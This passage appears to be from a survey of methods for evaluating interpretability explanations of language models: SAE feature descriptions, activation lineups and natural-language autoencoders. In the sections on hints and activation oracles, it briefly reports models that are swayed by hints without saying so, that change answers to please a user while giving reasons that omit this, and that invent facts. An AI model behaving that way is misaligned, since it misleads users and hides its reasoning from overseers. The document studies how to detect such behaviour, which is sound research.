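A score based on close negatives can no longer estimate how often the description is wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a description fits 100 active texts and only 11 inactive ones, giving it 90% precision. If the evaluator chose those 11 as the inactive texts, the description would score 0.5, just like the description with 1% precision. Close negatives are useful for finding faults in a description, but the score depends on how hard the evaluator made the test. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies chose negatives in the same way.

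*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to test features that seem to represent reasoning. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simpler patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. "Reasoning" would be the wrong description of a feature that tracks such a pattern, even if it fitted all of the feature's strongest examples.

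Evaluators can also tell the judge to watch for vagueness. When Meng and colleagues filtered their training descriptions, they told the judge to be conservative about words such as "things", "terms" and "important words". This may catch the emptiest descriptions, but "the word 'stop'" is concrete, and a judge can't recognize it as too broad without seeing a text where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive.

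### Writing new texts from the description

Another way to find over-broad descriptions is to have a model write texts that fit a description, then check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions and found that, for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the texts activated the feature. Those descriptions may have left out a necessary part of the context, although the model may also have written poor examples.

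Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine this test with three others. A language model both writes new texts and rates how clearly natural texts express the description. The four measures are:

- **Clarity:** whether new texts written from the description activate the feature more strongly than random natural texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether natural texts that fit the description activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
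- **Purity:** whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly fit the description.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the described concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, $|2A - 1|$, where $A$ is the probability that a text that fits the description activates the feature more strongly than one that doesn't. The score is 0 when the two groups of texts have the same activations and 1 when their activations don't overlap.

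Puri and colleagues measure purity as the average precision with which a feature's activation predicts the described concept. Detection does the reverse, using the description to predict the activation. Purity is low when the feature is also strongly active on texts outside the description. If the description is supposed to predict the feature, this is a failure of the description's recall, not of its precision.

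One of their examples shows why a single score is not enough. A feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close to the real concept. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will usually write about the kind people wear. Another feature's description is so broad that responsiveness and purity are low as well.

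Clarity does not detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a model writes ten sentences containing "don't stop", all ten will activate the "stop" feature, but they do not show that "won't stop" also activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same objection to all tests that rely only on generated examples.

Puri and colleagues applied their measures to existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on examples with high simulation scores. Many of the descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. Selecting the 10% with the best simulation scores barely improved clarity or responsiveness, and it lowered purity.

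They also compared SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, or from Puri and colleagues' own method.

| Descriptions | SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
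| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity fell the most in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for a model to find the exact wording for each one. If so, over-broad descriptions will become a bigger problem as SAEs grow.

### Differences in strength

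Detection and fuzzing do not account for how strongly a feature is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 80 synthetic features. Each was strongly active on one kind of scene, moderately active on a second and inactive on a third. Zhang and Wang wrote a correct description of each feature and an incorrect one that swapped the strong and moderate cases, then counted how often each scoring method rated the correct description higher.

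The most successful method gave the judge one scene of each kind and had it rank the three by strength. Its score, the share of trios ranked in exactly the right order, favoured the correct description for all 80 features. A method in which the judge sorted strengths into fixed intervals did so for 67. None of the yes/no methods, which included a version of fuzzing, did so for more than 22.

The comparison is deliberately hard for yes/no methods, because both descriptions fit exactly the same active scenes and a perfect yes/no judge should score them the same. The experiment shows what these methods can't detect, but it doesn't estimate how often real descriptions get the strengths wrong.

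Ranking can also penalize some broad descriptions. If a description fits a strongly active text and a weakly active one equally well, the judge can only guess which is stronger. Zhang and Wang used ranking on features from more than 600 SAEs, in a test where guessing would give the exact order one time in six. The judge got the exact order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

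### One description for many features

All these tests evaluate one feature at a time, so they can't show whether its description would fit another feature just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision. It is the counterpart of the better-known problem of one feature having several meanings.

McCann studied 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Marks and colleagues had labelled the features by hand for research on how features work together. The 722 features had 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

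McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Suppose somebody picks one of $N$ features at random and reads out its label. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, the mutual information between feature and label is

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, or 70%, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features. This is the same calculation as surprisal, except that it counts the features a description fits rather than the inputs it fits. The label "Plural nouns" provides only 2.8 bits and accounts for about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

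These numbers probably overstate the problem for an ordinary user. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers and two models, and a user normally knows which model and layer a feature belongs to. The sample also isn't random. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural or gender, so many of the features have related functions. But some duplicates are harder to dismiss, because ten features labeled "she" all came from the same part of the same layer, as did nine labeled "he".

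In another respect, the numbers may understate the duplication, because McCann counted only identical labels and so treated "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different. The annotators also wrote notes on 70 of the features, and more than half of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". In some notes on "plural nouns" features, the annotators mentioned algebra or scientific contexts, so they had noticed differences that the short labels left out.

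McCann expects collisions to be more common among machine-written descriptions but did not measure this. *SAEExplainer* (2026) provides some evidence about such descriptions by comparing the similarity of features' decoder directions with the similarity of their descriptions, using 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's descriptions tended to be broad even for features with very different directions, while those from the paper's own method were easier to tell apart.

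### Telling a feature from its neighbours

EleutherAI tried a test that could expose over-broad or duplicate descriptions. For each feature, they found the ten others with the most similar decoder directions. They ran detection as usual, but took the inactive passages from those that most strongly activated these neighbours. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and rose again when they used more distant neighbours.

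This suggests that the descriptions were too broad to distinguish similar features, but the test was flawed because similar features are often active on the same passages, and EleutherAI didn't remove passages on which both were active. The judge could therefore correctly label the original feature as active and be marked wrong. It is unclear how much of the fall this explains.

McCann's discrimination score avoids that flaw. It works as follows:

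1. The evaluator records which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For feature $f$, the evaluator finds the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each similar feature $g$, the evaluator picks pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$. The other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
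4. A judge reads the description of $f$ and gives the probability that $f$ is active on each text.
5. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability, averaged over the similar features.

If $J(t)$ is the judge's probability for text $t$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in other scientific writing. The description "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess and the score should be about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. If the judge gives both texts exactly the same probability, the formula counts the tie as a failure. A useless description could then score well below 0.5 unless the evaluator counts each tie as half a success.

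McCann suggests using eight similar features with four pairs each, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, but did not run the test on any descriptions. The best available indication of what would change is therefore EleutherAI's result, which comes from a version of the test with known errors in the answers.

McCann also proposes a correction that takes much less compute, which is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. An explainer could easily defeat this correction by adding a different meaningless word to each description, which would make every description unique but no more informative.

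### When similar features deserve the same description

Duplicate descriptions are sometimes accurate, because some features represent the same thing. McCann accepts this and calls such collisions "benign". For example, a model might represent plural nouns in several layers because it uses that information at several stages. Giving those features different descriptions would then be misleading.

Zhang and Wang measured how often features with similar decoder directions are active at the same token positions. They compared pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical.

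| Where the two features are active | Share of similar pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly the same positions | 29.9% |
| One feature's positions mostly inside the other's | 15.3% |
| Largely separate positions | 21.5% |
| Partly overlapping positions | 33.3% |

The reply is strongest for pairs of features that are active in nearly the same positions. The same description is probably right for both, and there may be too few texts that activate only one of them to run McCann's test. The fault, if there is one, is in the SAE, which learned the same feature twice.

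When one feature is active mostly at positions where a broader feature is also active, the two should usually have different descriptions. For example, the narrower feature might be active only on plural nouns in algebra, and the broader one on all plural nouns. The discrimination score works poorly here too, because it needs texts that activate only the narrower feature, and there are few.

The reply is weakest for features that are active at different positions. Zhang and Wang describe two features in Pythia 160M with a cosine similarity of 0.76. One is active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she", and the two features shared no active positions in a new set of texts. "Third-person pronouns" would be true of both but too broad a description of either.

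Such clear distinctions may be uncommon. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol examine similar pairs with separate positions, twice each, without telling it how they had chosen the pairs. Both times, it identified two distinct subtypes of the same concept for 15.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.3% for control pairs with dissimilar directions. For about half of the pairs, it had too little evidence to judge at least one of the features.

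McCann's way of choosing similar features could also miss the pronoun example, because features that are never active at the same position have a Jaccard similarity of 0 when compared token by token. Comparing whole passages would help only if the pronouns often appeared in the same passages. EleutherAI's method would find the pair because it compares decoder directions. An evaluator could choose neighbours by direction, as EleutherAI did, and then use only texts that activate one feature and not the other, as McCann proposes. Reporting how many neighbours had too few such texts would show how often the features themselves, rather than their descriptions, were hard to tell apart.

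## Can an explanation pick out one activation from similar ones?

EleutherAI's and McCann's tests of feature descriptions require a judge to tell a feature from its neighbours. Explanations of activations can be tested in a similar way. The judge reads an explanation and picks the one right match from several candidates, which may be source texts, activations or short statements about a conversation. An explanation such as "The model is processing text" fits every candidate equally well, so the judge can only guess.

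### Random candidates and near-copies

What else the test can detect depends on the wrong candidates. Suppose the explanation is for one of the two trademark conversations among the 1,000, and two other conversations are about renewing a copyright. The judge picks the candidate that fits the explanation best, and guesses if several fit equally well. It would then find the right conversation this often:

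| Explanation | Wrong candidates: nine random conversations | Nine other legal conversations | One copy with "trademark" changed to "copyright" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the model is processing text" | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| "a legal question" | 81% | 10% | 50% |
| "the user asks how to renew a trademark" | 99.5% | 91% | 100% |
| "the user asks how to renew a copyright" (false) | 98% | 60% | 0% |

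When the other candidates are random, naming the topic is nearly enough to pick out the right activation. The false copyright explanation does better than the true but vaguer "a legal question", because the trademark conversation is usually the closest match among the candidates. Including the near-copy as a candidate exposes the error every time.

A high score against a large random pool can therefore mean little. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) turned 1,000 activations into descriptions and each description back into an activation. The nearest original to the reconstructed activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev treats this as a sanity check, which mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

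### Alice, Bob and the book

Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar sentences to check that a judge was learning more than the topic from an explanation. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different for each. An explanation that mentions only that someone lent a book doesn't help the judge answer that question.

The judge answers the question about Alice's sentence twice, once with the explanation written for that sentence and once with the explanation written for Bob's, which serves as the hard negative. If $y$ is the correct answer and $p$ the probability the judge gives it, then

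$$\text{hard-negative separation} = \log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 80% with the right explanation and 20% with the wrong one, the separation is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the only information in both explanations is that somebody lent a book, the separation is zero.

To build the 658 pairs, Lek and colleagues took texts from 12 classification datasets, matched each with one that had similar wording, and wrote a question with a different answer for each text. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received each question with the two answers in both orders, which cancels any bias toward the first option.

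They then tracked the separation while training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. It started at roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates. By then, the judge typically assigned the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one.

The ratio can rise for two reasons, though. The right explanation may help the judge more, or the wrong one may mislead it more. Lek and colleagues separate these by also asking the judge each question with no explanation at all:

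$$\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y)}}_{\text{matched gain}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}}_{\text{mismatch penalty}}$$

The matched gain is the information gain from the right explanation. Most of the separation, and most of its rise, came from the mismatch penalty:

| | Before this training | Later in training |
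| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched gain | 0.19–0.29 nats | 0.31–0.49 nats |
| Mismatch penalty | 0.44–0.83 nats | 0.91–1.86 nats |

A good explanation can have a large penalty. An explanation of Bob's sentence should make the judge answer "Bob", which is wrong for Alice's sentence. The matched gain and the penalty come from the same judgments, because each explanation is the matched one for its own text and the hard negative for the other. Averaged over a pair, the separation is the mean log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer for an explanation's own text. Without an explanation, the judge gives the right answer a probability of 50%, so the matched gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few very confident judgments can make it large.

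This also means the separation is not a proper score. Suppose the explanations lead the judge to the right answer for 70% of texts. If the judge always reports 70% confidence, the separation averages 0.34 nats and the matched gain 0.08. If it always reports 99%, the separation rises to 1.8 nats, while the matched gain falls to −0.70. Explanations could therefore raise the separation just by sounding more definite.

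The matched gain is the safer measure, and it rose during training. The right explanation typically raised the judge's probability from 50% to between 60% and 67% at the start of training, and to between 68% and 82% later. So the explanations came to contain more of the details that distinguish similar texts, but they improved less than the separation suggests.

### Accounts with one claim changed

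Lek and colleagues paired real texts, which may differ in several ways besides the one the question is about. Denamganaï instead wrote incorrect candidates that each differed from the correct one in only one or two claims.

The source texts were 100 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Denamganaï ran them through Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, took one activation two tokens before the end of each, and had the model's released NLA explain it. The candidates for each conversation were short statements about it, which Denamganaï calls accounts:

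1. Qwen2.5-7B reads the conversation up to the chosen token and writes one or two sentences about one aspect: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user does or what the assistant does.
2. The same model checks this account against the transcript. It rejected 66 of 400.
3. The model edits the account into up to eight rivals, changing one or two claims in each. For example, it turned a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one.
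4. Filters remove any rival that introduces words found in the conversation, reads unnaturally or rewrites too much of the account.
5. The model compares each surviving rival with the true account, in both orders, and must prefer the true one both times.

The last step is a comparison because the model did poorly when Denamganaï asked only whether the transcript supported an account. It either rejected true accounts or, with looser wording, accepted plainly false ones, including the time-traveling adventure. The model has to see each pair in both orders because it tends to prefer whichever account comes first. When both accounts were true, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. The filters left 76 of 668 lineups with no rivals and 367 with fewer than eight. Usable lineups remained for 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

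A judge then reads the NLA's explanation and picks the account that follows from it. The judge's score is the share of rivals it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average, regardless of the number of rivals.

But a judge can beat 0.5 without any useful explanation. The rivals are all edits of the true account, so the true one may stand out as the sentence nobody has tampered with. To measure this, Denamganaï repeated the test with the explanation of a different conversation, which is a shuffled control, and called the result the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

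$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

For Qwen, a language-model judge scored 0.615 with the right explanations and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The gain is therefore (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 12%. If every lineup had contained eight rivals, these scores would mean the judge picked the true account about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one, compared with 11% by guessing. A reader who saw only the 0.615 would credit the explanations with all of the improvement over chance, which is more than twice what they contributed.

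### The right conversation, but not the right details

Denamganaï also ran an easier version, in which the wrong candidates were true accounts of other conversations. Denamganaï calls this identification, because the judge only has to find the right conversation. The test against edited rivals is discrimination, because the judge has to reject false claims about the right conversation. These are the gains for Qwen:

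| Judge and what it reads | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA's own reconstructor, NLA explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

As a judge, the reconstructor turns the explanation and each account into activations and compares their directions. The probe is a linear model trained on 700 other conversations. It predicts a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation and compares that prediction with each account.

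Both do slightly better than the language model in the middle column, but their gains nearly disappear when the true account is reworded, and the remaining gains are not statistically significant. Their scores had depended more on the wording of the true account than on its claims. The language model's 12.5% is small but statistically significant, though 96 conversations are too few to show that the language model is reliably better than the other two.

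For Gemma, the language-model judge gained about 25% from the explanations, with or without rewording. That is twice the figure for Qwen but only a quarter of what it gained from the transcript. Its gain on identification was 77%.

The judge did not cause the poor result. When Denamganaï added a sentence about the made-up word "zorblax" to the true account and mentioned the word alongside the explanation, the judge scored 0.976. The details were also not hard to find in the conversation, since a small model that only estimates whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript but nothing significant from the explanations.

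A private code that only an NLA's own reconstructor can read doesn't explain the failure for Qwen. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it read Qwen's explanations about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage with Gemma's explanations, but only when the true explanation kept its original wording.

Other ways of putting activations into words did no better. Denamganaï prompted Gemma's activation oracle with "Describe this text." The judge gained 19% from the oracle's answers when the oracle read the same layer as the NLA, and 8% when it read its default layer. This was a single generic request that the oracle had not been trained on, so the result is weak evidence of what an oracle could do if asked about the disputed claim. The logit lens, which lists the tokens that the activation makes most likely, gave a gain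 of at most 7%.

An explanation can have a low gain because it omits the disputed detail, even if it says nothing false about it. When Denamganaï compared the oracle's answers with the NLA's explanations of the same activations, 84% of the concepts in the NLA's text had no support in the oracle's. In the first examples Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the upcoming reply. A lineup about the topic would favour the oracle in such cases, even if both texts were true.

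The exact size of the gains may also be unreliable. The transcript's result is near-perfect partly because the filters kept only rivals that a model reading the transcript had already rejected. The floor has the same problem as the mismatch penalty, because an explanation of another conversation may push the judge towards a rival instead of leaving it neutral. When Gemma's reconstructor judged Qwen's explanations, it scored 0.445 with the right explanation, which is worse than guessing. The gain was still 18%, because it scored only 0.323 with the wrong one. A third run with no explanation, like the one Lek and colleagues used, would show how much of a gain comes from the wrong explanation misleading the judge.

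### Did the hint cause the answer?

Readers can learn what a conversation is about from the transcript, so an NLA explanation is more valuable if it makes a true claim about the model that the transcript can't confirm or rule out. Such claims are much harder to test. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words is enough to identify the activation. To test the claim about purpose, an evaluator would need a rival explanation that keeps the words but gives a different purpose, and would need to know which purpose was correct.

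Denamganaï found one case where this is possible. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. It answered each question once without a hint and once with each of four hints: a professor's opinion, a data tag containing the answer, a visible grading function, or an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. The hints raised the share of answers that matched the hinted wrong option by 15 to 35 percentage points.

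Suppose the correct answer is A, but the model answers B without a hint. If a hint says that a professor favors D and the model then answers D, the hint caused the answer. If the hint says that the professor favors B and the model answers B, the hint changed nothing. In both transcripts, the model gives the letter named in the hint. To tell the cases apart, the judge would need the run without a hint, which the judge doesn't see. The judge has to choose between an account stating that the hint caused the answer and one stating that the model would have given it anyway.

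In this set-up, a hint that changes the answer always points to a wrong option, while a hint that changes nothing points to the model's own answer, which is often right. A judge that knows the subject could therefore blame the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, this rule scores 0.82 without using any information about the model. Shuffling the explanations doesn't reveal this shortcut, because it also separates the judge from the question. Denamganaï therefore separately scored the cases in which the hint pointed to a wrong option, giving equal weight to hints that changed the answer and hints that didn't, so that the rule scores 0.5.

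On those cases, no judge that read the explanations gained more than about 8%, for either Qwen or Gemma. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and the moment of answering. Judges couldn't even use them to tell which of the four hints was in the prompt, although the transcript states it.

But the activations did contain relevant information. A linear probe trained to separate the cases where the hint mattered from those where it didn't had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 on the general-knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the correct answers doesn't help.

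The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanations. The probe learned from labelled examples of this exact distinction, while the judge had none. Denamganaï also tested the probe at nine token positions and chose the best one using the same prompts, so the probe's scores for Qwen are partly luck. A probe can also succeed without finding any representation of the hint's influence. For example, it could be detecting lower confidence, if the model is less sure of an answer when it follows a hint.

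Bazzani and Mossing gave their judge more help in a similar test on Qwen3-8B. In each case, the model saw 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. The researchers kept the cases where the model answered the last question wrongly and reran them without the misleading square. They labelled the model as misled by the square if it now answered correctly, and as simply mistaken if it gave the same wrong answer. The judge read an NLA explanation from the final square, along with 48 explanations of other labelled cases, so it could learn to use indirect signs even if no explanation mentioned the square.

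The judge's scores rose during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stopped improving. Giving the NLA more layers and positions to read didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and cite the failure of NLAs on CHIVE. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general rule. But the two studies used different models, hints and token positions, so both conclusions could be correct for the cases studied.

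Activation oracles have a similar weakness. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a model changed its answer to suit the user and then gave reasons that never mentioned the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning that the user's preference hadn't affected. It showed some ability to choose among several plausible reasons why a model had backtracked, but that task is easier because the correct answer is one of the options.

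### Labels from the transcript and the limits of one activation

Apart from the hint experiment, these tests mostly take their labels from the source text. When the text settles a fact, the activation can't contain more information about it than the text does, and the explanation can't contain more than the activation, because the activation is computed from the text and the explanation from the activation. The lineups therefore measure how much of the transcript's information remains in the explanation, and the upper limit is the score of a judge who reads the transcript. That limit doesn't apply to facts about the model itself, since an activation also depends on the model's weights.

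Real judges complicate this argument, because they can't use everything in a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so the explanations had helped Qwen use information that a stronger judge could already find in the text. V-information can measure this kind of gain.

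A true account of the conversation may also concern a detail that isn't in the activation. The model can attend to the activations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to copy everything into the one near the end. An NLA that explains only that activation would then fail the lineup even if it described the activation perfectly.

Denamganaï's probe gives some idea of how often this happens. If the probe had predicted the transcript's numerical summary exactly, it would have gained 81% against the edited rivals, or 60% with the true account reworded. Its actual predictions gained 17% and 5%. Much of the detail was therefore either missing from the activation or not in a form that a general-purpose linear probe could find. Denamganaï reports the same pattern in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), where similar probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately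 than the gist. The hint experiment suggests that probes trained for one question at a time might find more.

What an explanation reveals depends a good deal on the choice of token. At the last token of the hint, the NLA's explanations did echo the hint's content, whether or not the hint went on to change the answer. In models that Bazzani and Mossing tested for keeping a secret word, explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so averaging activations over more tokens made the word harder to recover. But when a model invented a fact because a tool was broken, averaging over more tokens made the explanations more likely to reveal the invention, until the average included tokens beyond the invented passage.

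An evaluator could therefore let the explainer read several positions, but the explainer could then pass by copying the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive positions at once. Its explanations contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied exactly from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. In the extreme case, an explainer that copied out the whole conversation without interpreting anything would beat every other explainer in a lineup whose answers come from the transcript.

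## Rebuilding the activation from its explanation

An NLA can be tested without the candidate accounts, true-account labels, and judge that a lineup needs. Its reconstructor uses only the explanation to estimate the original activation. If the estimate is close, the explanation must have contained information about that activation. Because the test needs no labels, researchers can also train on it. Bazzani and Mossing scored about a million explanations this way in each of their standard training runs.

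### Training an NLA

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that plain copies train badly, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. They therefore give both models a warm start, using descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads text snippets that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's description from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from Claude's description.

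The rest of the training is reinforcement learning and no longer uses Claude's texts. Each step works as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take activations $h$ from one layer and rescale them to length 1.
2. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor reads each explanation, without seeing the activation, and outputs a vector $\hat h$.
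4. Each explanation earns the reward $-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the explanations that did best for their activation.
5. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations to make its error smaller.

A penalty also lowers the reward when the verbalizer's choice of words drifts away from the style it learned in the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

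$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that outputs $\bar h$ for every explanation has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps.

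### Why generic text earns nothing

If the verbalizer writes "the model is processing text" for every activation, the reconstructor always gets the same input and so always gives the same output. The constant output with the smallest squared error is the mean activation, so the FVE can't rise above 0.

More generally, the best response to an explanation $z$ is the mean of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$. Call this mean $m(z)$. If the reconstructor may output a vector of any length, the highest possible FVE is

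$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(z)-\bar h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the variance that lies between groups of activations with different explanations. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a legal question" for the 50 legal conversations among the 1,000 and "not a legal question" for the rest. If the squared distance between the two groups' means happens to equal the total variance, the FVE is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5%.

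FVE therefore depends mostly on whether an explanation captures the largest differences between activations, which may not be what a reader wants to know. A detail that barely changes the activation adds almost nothing to the score, even if it narrows the input down to one conversation in a million.

### Carthage

Researchers used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to test what training does to useless text. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, to all of Claude's warm-start texts. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence had disappeared from all explanations.

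The reward doesn't penalize such a sentence directly, because the reconstructor can ignore it. But the explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, and words that vary with the activation help the reconstructor more than words that don't. Without a length limit, an explanation could contain any number of platitudes without losing reward.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked Claude to include a love of Carthage in its texts in a way that would be hard to remove. For example, Claude compared an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and to 0.6% within 200. At the end of the run, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned Carthage, neither with any affection, and one of these was about Carthage College. The researchers suspect that training replaced the metaphors with shorter wording because they were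 a long-winded way of saying something useful.

### Informativeness during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether explanations become more informative as the FVE rises. They used five tests in which they knew some of what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. For example, on a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

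The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. This is only weak evidence about FVE itself, because the target models differ so much, but it does mean that FVE is not a reliable way to rank NLAs for different models.

Bazzani and Mossing tracked more tests over 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLAs continued to get better at revealing secret words and artificially added concepts. But while their reconstruction reward was still improving, they got worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a method, such as Vieta's formula, that Qwen might plausibly have used to solve a maths problem without writing out any steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that are more useful for rebuilding the vector.

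Some of those details may just be the last few words of the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that took the text's last 12 tokens as input instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

### False claims in explanations that reconstruct well

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models reconstruct activations well, even though most of their claims fail a source check. Lek and colleagues give these figures for each NLA:

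| Target model | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the explanation these claims take up | Accuracy on classification questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

The table probably overstates how much of the text is false, because some unsupported claims may be true of the activation. That reason does not apply to the invented names and quotations.

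Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models and measured how the explanations changed. They combined the share of failing claims and the number of writing defects into one index. Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model.

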